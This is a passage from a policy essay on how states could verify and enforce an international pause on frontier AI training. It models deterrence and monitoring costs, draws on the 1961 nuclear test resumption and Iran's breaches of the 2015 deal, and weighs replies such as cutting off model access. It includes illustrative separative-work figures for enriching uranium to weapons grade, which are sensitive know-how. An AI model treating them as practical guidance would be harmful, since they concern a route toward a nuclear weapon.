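These payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma. A leader that discovers a breach in time can restart and get 1.0 or keep waiting and get 0.6, so it restarts. In general, the threat is credible if

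(chance of surviving a race) × (value of the control regained) > extra development cost + (extra risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival).

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8.

The threat can fail if a race is dangerous enough. In Gan's simulation of the two countries' development, as opposed to the payoff table, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The left side then falls to 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather let the follower go ahead, and inspections can't deter a follower that knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In this version, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4.

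If AI is much safer than that, the agreement has a different problem. If racing carries a 28 percent risk, the leader would restart from the first day, but the states would gain so little from pausing that they would pay for adequate inspections only until month 0.1.

### How much monitoring would deter a breach

Let *m* be the average number of times per month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach. If *m* is 0.05, they would take 20 months on average to find it. The chance that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw).

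A state that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does, while complying gives it 2.5. It has no reason to cheat if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring this takes.

Monitoring costs each state 27*m* in Gan's example. A state that could get 1.0 from a race will not join an agreement that leaves it with less, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Together, the two limits mean the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9.

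| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average detection that still deters | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

In month 24 inspectors could still deter a breach, but they would cost so much that both states would rather race. Even before month 18.9, meeting both limits doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each state would still race if it expected the other to.

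Inspectors who need 31 months on average to detect a breach can deter one that takes 12, because deterrence only has to make cheating no better than complying on average. At this level of monitoring, a follower that cheats has a 32 percent chance of being caught before the breach is complete. Its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, the same as for complying.

This also means that a follower that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government might try because it miscalculates or values control more highly than the model assumes, and its rival would then have poor odds of stopping it. Even if the states spent as much on monitoring as the pause is worth to them, inspectors would catch only about 49 percent of breaches within the first 12-month window. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, *m* would have to be about 0.19. The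 states would pay for that only if monitoring cost less than 30 percent of what Gan assumes.

How much risk to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban while Washington wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

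### What moves the date

The date of month 18.9 is sensitive to the assumptions, as Gan shows by changing them one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
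| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | Never supportable |
| The two states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both states carry out the same safety research | 25.5 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the date is month 31.8 only because the pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

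The main example assumes that the leader can restart at once. How realistic that is depends on what it has kept ready, much as a nuclear state may stay prepared to resume testing. A leader whose chips are already running could move them from customer services to research. If it has to build a data centre first, ℓ may be far too long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. In Gan's example, any delay of more than about five months (12 − 6.89 = 5.11) rules out the agreement from the start. A delay of four months would leave it supportable for just under four months.

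Based on the construction figures, Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement. That is short enough for members to resume development by the time an outsider with newly acquired chips could build a data centre as quickly as possible. But if a member also had to wait four months before responding to a breach, the wait would use up most of the time available. So an agreement would need a much faster procedure for responding to a violation than for withdrawing.

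Rivals that are closer in strength have less time. A follower that does more of its own research doesn't slow down as much when it runs out of things to copy. If it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it makes up six months in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the critical window to 3.45 months, which would make an agreement possible even in this case, at least at the start.

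When two states have equally good models, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. Gan therefore asks how long it takes to build a decisive lead. In Gan's example, no agreement can be sustained if six months' progress is decisive, but if 12 months' progress is needed, an agreement lasts until month 12.4.

The main example may be too optimistic for the United States and China. In it, the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 China had about a fifth as many advanced chips as the United States. Under Gan's rule that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, a fifth of the compute would support about 45 percent of the leader's pace. In the closest case Gan calculates, 42 percent, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement is supportable only until month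 2.5. The estimate that China would need a year to catch up therefore looks too long, unless Chinese companies get much less out of their chips.

The leader could gain time by restricting the follower's access to chips or by protecting its own methods. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or its rate of copying adds about 0.6 months. Neither measure requires an agreement, though a follower might refuse to sign one with a state that was taking such measures.

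Shared safety research leaves the catch-up time unchanged but makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, the chance of a catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent in the payoff table raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and each state will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window drops from 6.89 to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but this would cancel the benefit only if it raised monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

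### How far to trust these numbers

Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is invented too, so the month in which an agreement fails in the model can't be used to predict when a real treaty would fail. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks while compute grows, which happens in every variation that starts with a window. Limiting the growth of compute as well as its use would keep the catch-up time at 12 months in the model, but in reality better algorithms would probably still shorten it.

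The model is also of little use for judging matched responses. The leader can only restart or wait, and a follower that has begun to cheat can't return to compliance. These assumptions rule out a smaller reply that persuades the follower to stop. If the leader restarts in time, both states return to an even race, which ignores any gain the violator keeps. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms.

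Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the follower has won once it catches up with the paused leader. Gan calculates what happens if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If what matters is reaching that level first, the follower's breach fails even though nobody responds to it for three years. Overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better models to attack the leader's computer networks.

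*AI breakout time* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines *T* by the danger instead of by the rival's position, as the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to one that could automate AI research completely or help someone carry out a biological attack. The former nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. Because better models speed up research, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than the fifth before it. A limit set just below the danger level could therefore leave too little time to catch a violator, even if every permitted model was safe.

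The post proposes a breakout time of two to three years, so that governments would probably still have one year to react even if that estimate were far too long. Its author believes AI is only one or two years from fully automating AI research. If so, a pause at the present level would already leave too little time, and the author's "gut instinct" is to destroy the weights of some of the best current models. The post also suggests holding fewer chips, which would slow a violator and is easier to check than deletion.

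### Catching a run before it finishes

The violator's lead may take months to become decisive, but much of its gain is irreversible once training ends. In the earlier example, the forbidden run passes the ceiling on day 116 and finishes on day 347, so inspectors have 231 days to stop it. If they stop it on day 200, the violator has a model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁷. With three times as many chips, the violator would pass the ceiling on day 39 and finish on day 116, which leaves inspectors 77 days.

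Daley's distinction between information and warning applies here. A government that learns of the run on day 350 can still restart its own programme, and in Gan's model that may be soon enough. But it can no longer prevent the model from being created, and the violator may already have copied it. Daley therefore argues that an agreement must include attestation during training, in which chips or their operators continuously produce hard-to-forge records of what they are doing. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could quickly demand access if the two didn't match. States would also have to declare large runs in advance, so a large undeclared run would be suspicious before it reached any ceiling.

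Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes ways to detect or prevent forbidden training runs. A data centre could log everything its chips did, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could exchange the small amounts of data needed to answer users' questions but not the large amounts needed to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access for this, but wouldn't need to see the operator's code. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development.

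Frequent reports also help spies. Daley warns that a series of attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records how reliable a country's computers are. A state that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this loss of secrets. If each state cared as much about that loss as about the resources, the effective cost would double, and no agreement would be possible in the example.

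Attestation also covers only chips that inspectors know about. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a run spread across many small sites is even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, so that a violator would have trouble assembling a hidden cluster. If a violator already has one, inspectors have no records to check, and *D* depends on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

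## Two nuclear cases in which a breach produced knowledge

No state has yet had to respond to a breach of a limit on AI training, but states have exceeded nuclear limits on activities that produce know-how as well as hardware. The Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing in 1961, and from 2019 Iran went beyond the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal.

### An informal pause in testing

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from October 31 while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the pause, and Soviet tests went on until November 3. After that, neither country tested for 34 months. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes what followed. Ogle, a scientist, had helped run American tests since 1945, and four colleagues finished the book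 after his death.

The pause had no agreed text and no inspectors, and by 1961 each side expected the other to end it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing if the talks failed. The Soviet negotiator warned that French tests might compel his country to resume testing too. In July Khrushchev told the American official John McCloy that Soviet scientists were pressing him to test a 100-megaton bomb, and that he had cheered them up by predicting that the United States would test first. Burr and Montford (2003) conclude that pressure for testing on both sides ended the moratorium. The Soviet resumption was a less clear-cut breach than a treaty violation, but the Soviet Union had prepared for it in secret while the talks continued.

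Moscow announced on August 30 that it would resume testing and exploded its first device on September 1. It ran 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above one megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. President John F. Kennedy gave the yield of the largest as 58 megatons, and Ogle's book gives 63. Official Russian figures in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* put it at 50. The American figures were 16 and 26 percent too high, so even a bomb's yield can be hard to measure accurately enough to match it exactly.

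### Two weeks underground, eight months in the air

The United States exploded a device under the Nevada desert on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet test. This early reply was mostly political. General Austin Betts, who managed weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, told the laboratories that meeting the schedule mattered more than the data. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that such a small test might go unnoticed unless Washington announced it, and asked for one big enough for foreign observers to detect.

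Even this speed owed a lot to luck. During the pause, contractors had dug eight or ten usable test sites in Nevada, partly for research on detecting underground explosions, and the laboratories had kept their test staff busy with related projects. Ogle's editors stress that contingency planning contributed little.

No similar measure had protected the ability to test in the atmosphere. The United States had dismantled most of its Pacific test sites, and on June 30, two months before the Soviet announcement, it dissolved the task force that ran them. Kennedy said in November that he had ordered preparations for atmospheric tests. American aircraft began dropping test devices over the Pacific in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. They dropped 24 near Christmas Island.

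Tests that used rockets to carry warheads to high altitude went badly at first. In June, controllers destroyed one warhead in flight after losing track of the missile, and another missile broke up 59 seconds after launch and scattered debris over the launch site. Later attempts succeeded, but in one of the most important, the instruments were positioned wrongly, which spoiled much of the data on X-ray damage.

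The American reply did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Soviet tests released 86 megatons in 1961 and 134 megatons in 1962, together 77 percent of the energy from all Soviet nuclear tests.

In the address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised far fewer tests than the Soviet Union had carried out, and only those that American security required. He was concerned about what a further Soviet series might achieve if the United States made no progress, rather than about matching the tests already carried out.

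### What the American tests restored

According to Kennedy, more than half of the 1961 Soviet tests served to develop new weapons, especially warheads that were light for their explosive power. Others measured how nuclear explosions at high altitude affected radar and communications. He did not think the series had given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he expected its laboratories to work on the data for two or three years.

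In August 1963, after both countries had finished testing in the air, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* put the Soviet Union ahead in high-yield weapons and in knowledge of their effects, about level at intermediate yields, and somewhat behind at low ones. A full year of American tests had therefore not closed the high-yield gap. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, then under discussion, would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allow them underground. The Joint Chiefs concluded that under these rules the United States could not overtake the Soviet Union in high-yield weapons, whereas the Soviet Union could probably catch up in low-yield ones.

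In the terms used for AI, the Soviet Union had a retained gain, and the new limit made it permanent. But the gain did not matter much. The Joint Chiefs, who supported the treaty, had never considered the very largest weapons important. Counting bombs, missiles and aircraft as well as technology, they judged the United States clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. A violator can keep nearly everything it learned and still gain little advantage if that knowledge is only a small part of what determines the balance.

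The treaty was close to an offer Khrushchev had rejected in September 1961, when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests that produced fallout. Khrushchev objected that the West would keep improving its weapons underground. He may have found such a ban easier to accept once his scientists had finished their largest tests, although the Cuban missile crisis and other events had also intervened.

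Robert Thorn, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that tests after the moratorium had revealed technical problems in several American weapons, a finding that had little to do with matching the Soviet Union. Some of these weapons had entered the arsenal untested during the pause because designers trusted their calculations. Ogle's editors believe that a large part of the arsenal would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the pause had continued. All four had worked in nuclear testing and argue against a complete ban, so this may be the most pessimistic reading of the evidence. But the evidence suggests that a pause can weaken a state that complies, even if nobody cheats.

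### Readiness instead of testing in advance

The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the Soviet Union might suddenly abandon the new treaty and begin another long series of atmospheric tests, as it had in 1961. The United States could not guard against this by continuing its own atmospheric tests without giving up the treaty, so the Joint Chiefs asked for four safeguards: a vigorous underground test programme, strong weapons laboratories, the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of Soviet activity.

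Standing readiness, the third of these, was a way to shorten ℓ, the delay before a response takes effect. It didn't need to eliminate the delay. The Joint Chiefs thought that anything the Soviet Union learned from secret tests would have only a minor effect on the military balance, so the United States could wait for a breach and then respond.

Seventeen months earlier, Kennedy had rejected the same idea for an uninspected moratorium. He argued that the best scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that no laboratory could stay fully alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. The White House had studied this option and found it "impossible of execution".

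For a few years it worked better than he had predicted. The Air Force modified bombers to drop test devices and several other aircraft to measure the explosions. The New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported in September 1964 that the two responsible agencies would rehearse with unloaded weapons near Johnston Island in the Pacific, and that they hoped to be able to resume testing within two or three months of a breach.

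As a Soviet breach seemed less likely, the programme's money went to other programmes. In October 1969 the agencies cut the budget, accepted a longer delay and ended their joint exercises. By 1975 the Air Force had withdrawn its support and President Gerald Ford had deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard, so the programme had in effect expired after 12 years. The Soviet Union kept to the atmospheric ban throughout, but that doesn't show whether the programme deterred a breach, because Soviet compliance continued after the programme lapsed.

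The safeguards that lasted longest gave people useful work to do. Underground tests and weapons research were still going on in 1985, and Ogle's editors argue that a state can respond quickly only if the people it needs keep working on closely related projects. A state that tried to keep a training run ready would face the same difficulty. But active work also weakens the limit. The treaty ended the huge explosions in the air, but both countries went on improving their weapons, and the Soviet Union carried out 494 of its 715 tests after 1962.

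Preparations can also look like an intention to cheat. In the summer of 1961, before the Soviet tests, Betts put off drilling new test shafts until the end of August because he feared that news of American preparations would suggest that Washington was negotiating in bad faith. But Norman Ramsey, a physicist who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the talks would not suffer if the preparations became known. The 1963 safeguards largely avoided this problem because the United States announced them.

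### Iran's reversible steps

In the Iranian case, the reply itself produced the knowledge. Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran had no sanctions of its own to restore, so from mid-2019 it began to exceed the deal's limits in steps. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif said that Iran could reverse these steps if the European parties to the deal met their commitments under it.

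Iran's response appeared carefully designed to be reversible. It began with small breaches, holding more than the permitted 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas and enriching slightly above the 3.67 percent limit. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Iran could dilute the extra material or ship it abroad within months.

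Iran learned more from its later steps. It installed advanced centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. In early 2021 it produced uranium metal, the form used in the core of a bomb. In the UK government's *Iran's production of uranium metal in violation of the JCPoA* (2021), France, Germany and Britain objected that Iran had promised to do no research on uranium metallurgy for 15 years. The 2015 negotiators evidently saw that a stock of metal is easier to remove than the ability to make more. By August 2021 Iran had made some uranium metal enriched to 20 percent, according to the UK government's *E3 Statement on the JCPoA* (2021).

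The three European governments told the IAEA's board that some of Iran's measures "have irreversible consequences". According to Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, they also urged Iran to reverse every measure that went beyond the deal. The two statements are consistent because Iran could switch off a machine but would still know how to build it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, made much the same point in 2021.

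| Iran's step | How Iran could undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A larger stockpile | Dilute it or ship it abroad | Very little |
| Enrichment to 60 percent | Stop, and remove the material | Experience of running the machines at that level |
| Advanced centrifuges | Dismantle them and store them under seal | Designs, test results and manufacturing skill |
| Uranium metal | Hand it over or convert it | Knowledge of how to make it |
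| Less access for inspectors | Readmit them | A gap in their records |

In April 2021 an explosion damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Rudaw's *‘Grave concern’ from E3 as Iran vows to ramp up uranium enrichment* reported that Iran responded by starting to enrich uranium to 60 percent and promising to replace the damaged centrifuges with more advanced ones. The European governments expected this to increase its enrichment capacity significantly. Iran lost centrifuges in the attack but still had the skill to install better ones.

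### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the stockpile, the enrichment level and the machines. Engineers measure the effort in separative work. If a plant turns an amount *F* of uranium into an amount *P* of product and leaves *W* behind, the separative work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)),

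and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. For one bomb, take 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in material enriched to 90 percent. For illustration, suppose a plant could make this from natural uranium in exactly a year.

| Starting material | Separative work needed | Time at this plant | Time with ten times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 units | 12 months | 5 weeks |
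| About 840 kg at 3.67 percent | 1,460 units | 3.3 months | 10 days |
| About 49 kg at 60 percent | 62 units | 4 days | 10 hours |

These times exclude rearranging the machines and building the bomb, so the actual times would be longer. But uranium at 60 percent has already received about 99 percent of the separative work needed for a bomb.

By July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks, when the deal had aimed for at least a year. In the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, March 2025* (2025), the European governments said Iran was producing roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb every six weeks. The UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, June 2025* (2025) put Iran's installed capacity at more than ten times the agreed limit.

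Iran could in principle have lengthened its breakout time again. A state in the last column of the table would go from 10 hours back to 12 months if it gave up its 60 percent material and removed nine tenths of its capacity. But that calculation counts only the centrifuges that inspectors know about. Iran's engineers would still know how to build the new centrifuges, and if these do five times as much work as the old ones, a secret plant would need only a fifth as many.

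Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that Iran had given up every centrifuge. Crisis Group reports that Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 to limit their access. By March 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made in the meantime. A government can readmit inspectors within days, but they can't observe what was made while they were away, so refusing inspections is less reversible than it looks if the country is producing something at the time.

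In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. That September the European governments said that Iran's whole stockpile of enriched uranium had been unaccounted for since mid-June, according to the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, September 2025* (2025). Before the attacks, the stockpile had been the easiest part of the programme to reverse, because inspectors could weigh it and watch it leave the country.

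### Where AI differs

In both cases the knowledge was useful only with a lot of hardware. A country with a good centrifuge design still has to make rotors that survive very high speeds, build a plant and find uranium, and a country with test data still has to build warheads and missiles. An AI model's weights are closer to a finished product because they need only chips to run.

Nuclear know-how did not compound much either. Each test helped scientists plan the next, and experience with one centrifuge helps engineers design another, but people still did the work at about the same pace. AI models, unlike centrifuges, already help develop their successors, although it is still disputed whether a lead would then grow without more compute.

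The Soviet breach was also impossible to miss, because Moscow announced it in advance and American aircraft could collect radioactive debris from explosions in the air. A state could run a forbidden AI model internally for months without producing any comparable sign.

Finally, slow replies did less harm because the technology moved slowly. The United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests, and the military balance hardly changed. Iran's departures went on for about six years before the 2025 attacks. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost fivefold in eight months. An eight-month delay would also be too long for the pause in Gan's main example.

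## Responding through deployment instead of training

Iran tried to keep its response reversible but still gained knowledge it could not unlearn, because its later steps produced something new. A state responding to an AI breach might avoid this by changing how it uses models instead of training another one. That could mean two different things, only one of which creates no new weights.

### Two designs under one name

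The injured state can respond through deployment in two ways. It can train a model to match the violator's, then store it and promise not to use it. Or it can stay below the training ceiling and change who may use its existing models, and for what.

Suppose the violator has finished its training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A state that wants to train a matching model but withhold it from use needs 347 days on 100,000 chips. It then has a new set of weights, and its staff know how to produce them again. The state can start or stop using the model within hours, so the use is reversible. Promising to withhold the model doesn't make the weights or the know-how any less permanent.

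While a model is withheld, it isn't used to find software flaws or speed up research, and its owner can keep the files offline, where they are harder to steal. The owner can also respond very quickly later by deploying it. But a stored model does nothing to offset the violator's gain, and the violator can't tell whether it is really in storage.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a larger version of this promise, in which the United States acquires overwhelming AI capabilities and tries to convince its rivals that it won't use them to threaten their survival. A promise that looks sincere today may not hold once breaking it would bring enormous gains, and a later government may want different things. An aggressive state could also feign restraint until it had the advantage. Patell and Guest find that such a commitment is hard to make credible if the United States is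 certain to be the only one with these capabilities, and easier if rivals are unsure what it can do and what it wants. A government would gain less by breaking its promise if its model only matched the violator's, so the problem is milder in that case. But the violator would still have to take the other government's word for what it does in its data centres.

Changing access creates no new weights, but to respond this way the state needs an unreleased model, chips that it can move to other work, or a service that the violator would miss.

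### The reversibility rule in international law

International law already favours responses that a state can reverse. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles on states' responsibility for wrongful acts. The articles define a countermeasure as a step that would normally break an obligation but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. Article 49 allows countermeasures only to induce the violator to meet its obligations. As far as possible, the responding state must choose countermeasures that let it resume meeting the obligation it has suspended.

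The commission's commentary says that countermeasures should restore a lawful situation and should not lead to "the creation of new situations which cannot be rectified". A training run above the ceiling creates such a situation, because the responding state keeps the model. The words "as far as possible" leave that state some room to argue that nothing milder would have worked.

Changing access usually raises no such problem. The commission distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as an embargo or the end of voluntary aid. Unless a treaty promises the violator access to a model, cutting off that access is retorsion, and Article 49 doesn't apply. Retorsion also saves time, because only countermeasures require a state to demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

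The commission does not require the reply to concern the same obligation as the breach, though it thinks a reply in kind is more likely to be proportionate. It warned in its draft commentary that requiring replies in kind would favour a violator whose conduct the injured state was not prepared to copy. A government that supports a ceiling because it considers large training runs dangerous would not be prepared to answer a breach with a large run of its own.

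A state that takes countermeasures after a false alarm may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. If it wrongly suspended a service that it had promised to provide, it can restore the service and pay compensation, but if it responded with a training run, it can only pay compensation.

### A graded list of replies

Two states could agree on a list of replies in advance, so each would know what to expect. The table lists replies roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. The speeds are rough estimates for a state whose chips are already running.

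| Reply | Speed | Cost to the violator | Cost to the responder | Left after withdrawal | How the violator could confirm withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the violator's access to AI services | Hours to days | Loses the tools and a source to copy from | Lost sales and trust | Very little | Its users log in again |
| Release a held-back model to selected users | Days to weeks | Flaws it hoped to exploit get fixed | Risk of leaks, and chips to run the service | Saved outputs and repaired software | Only partly, from users who report that access has ended |
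| Move compute to agreed uses | Hours to days | Faces better defences or faster research | Other users lose those chips | The results of the work | Records of what the chips are doing |
| Prepare a training run without starting it | Weeks to months | Has less time before a matching run could finish | Staff time, and idle chips if it reserves them | Data, code and plans | It can see chips return to other work, but not that the plans are gone |
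| Train in stages, with a halt at each checkpoint | Months | Loses its lead step by step | The full cost of each stage, and the risks of a stronger model | Weights and know-how | It can see that training has stopped, but not that every copy is gone |

Suspending access hurts a violator most if the violator is behind and learns from the leader's models. In Gan's example of a follower six months behind a halted leader, catching up would take about 16.5 months instead of 12 if losing access halved the rate of copying, and 30 months if it ended copying. But a follower would still have other ways to copy.

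A developer can release a model to selected users while keeping the weights. China Books Review's *Before parity* describes such tight controls for Claude Mythos, under which the developer's engineers would run the tests on each company's code and the amount of text the model processes would be capped. If the injured state gives the operators of its power grid and banks access to a withheld model, they can fix flaws before the violator exploits them. Those repairs outlast the response but threaten nobody, so a lasting gain for the responder is not always a problem.

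For the same reason, the list of agreed uses for extra compute might favour defence over research. Keeping up through research would also take a lot of compute. In the Greenblatt formula, doubling R&D compute multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37 percent. If the violator's new model has doubled its pace of research, the responder would need about 4.7 times as much R&D compute to match it. Even after the chips went back to other work, the responder's researchers would still have whatever they had discovered.

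Besides writing plans, a state could prepare for a run by keeping a model trained to the permitted ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and ready to continue. A matching reply would then take 231 days instead of 347 on 100,000 chips, or 77 days on 300,000. At the prices implied by the earlier example, holding 100,000 chips idle would cost almost $5 million a day, so the state would probably let them serve customers until it needed them. Readiness could decay if nobody had related work to do, as American readiness for atmospheric nuclear tests did. The rival might also mistake the preparations for a planned breach.

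Training in stages limits the damage from a false alarm. Suppose the responder continues past the ceiling in steps of 0.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, pausing after each, and each step takes 58 days on 100,000 chips. If inspectors clear the accused state during the first pause, the responder has still broken the limit, but by only a quarter of the amount needed to match the violator's supposed total.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a way to document such stages. Developers would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Because the proposal is meant for safety testing, its waiting period blocks the use of a checkpoint but lets training continue. Annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought that developers would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing,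 and that methods would improve during the wait and make the next step larger. A staged reply would have to accept these drawbacks, because its purpose is to halt training. An auditor could use a hash to confirm which weights existed on a given day, but not to find out whether the developer has others that it never filed.

### Access cut off and restored in 2026

The speeds for suspending access are realistic. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. By the next day, Anthropic had shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

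The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the following day. Access to Mythos 5 returned in steps, beginning a week earlier with a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. DW describes the conditions for lifting the controls, set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

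The government acted because it had identified vulnerabilities that might allow misuse. No foreign state had broken an agreement, so this was not retaliation. The case is still encouraging about the mechanics of a reply, because the government cut off access within about a day, restored it gradually in return for specific commitments, and kept the ability to cut it off again. But it doesn't show whether a foreign government would change its conduct to get access back.

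The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a government can restrict use inside a company as well as sales to customers. A rival would have found the internal restriction much harder to check, because anyone with an account could see that the public service had stopped, but only people inside Anthropic could see which employees were still using the models.

### Research without release

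That difference matters because a developer can gain a lot from a model it never releases. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure networks. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code, design experiments and help build a successor.

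Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading companies to rely increasingly on models they keep internal. Releasing a model publicly takes effort away from research, because the companies have to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting and deal with legal questions. As progress speeds up, the same delay between internal use and release also creates a larger gap in ability between internal and public models. If time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a three-month delay would make the internal models' time horizons 3.2 times as long as the public models', instead of 1.8 times.

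However it defines "withheld", a state that trains a model but withholds it therefore has to say whether its own researchers may use it. Allowing this can restore the balance in research, but the violator then faces a working model, and the gains from that research are permanent. Forbidding it makes the response easier to withdraw, but the violator's lead can keep growing.

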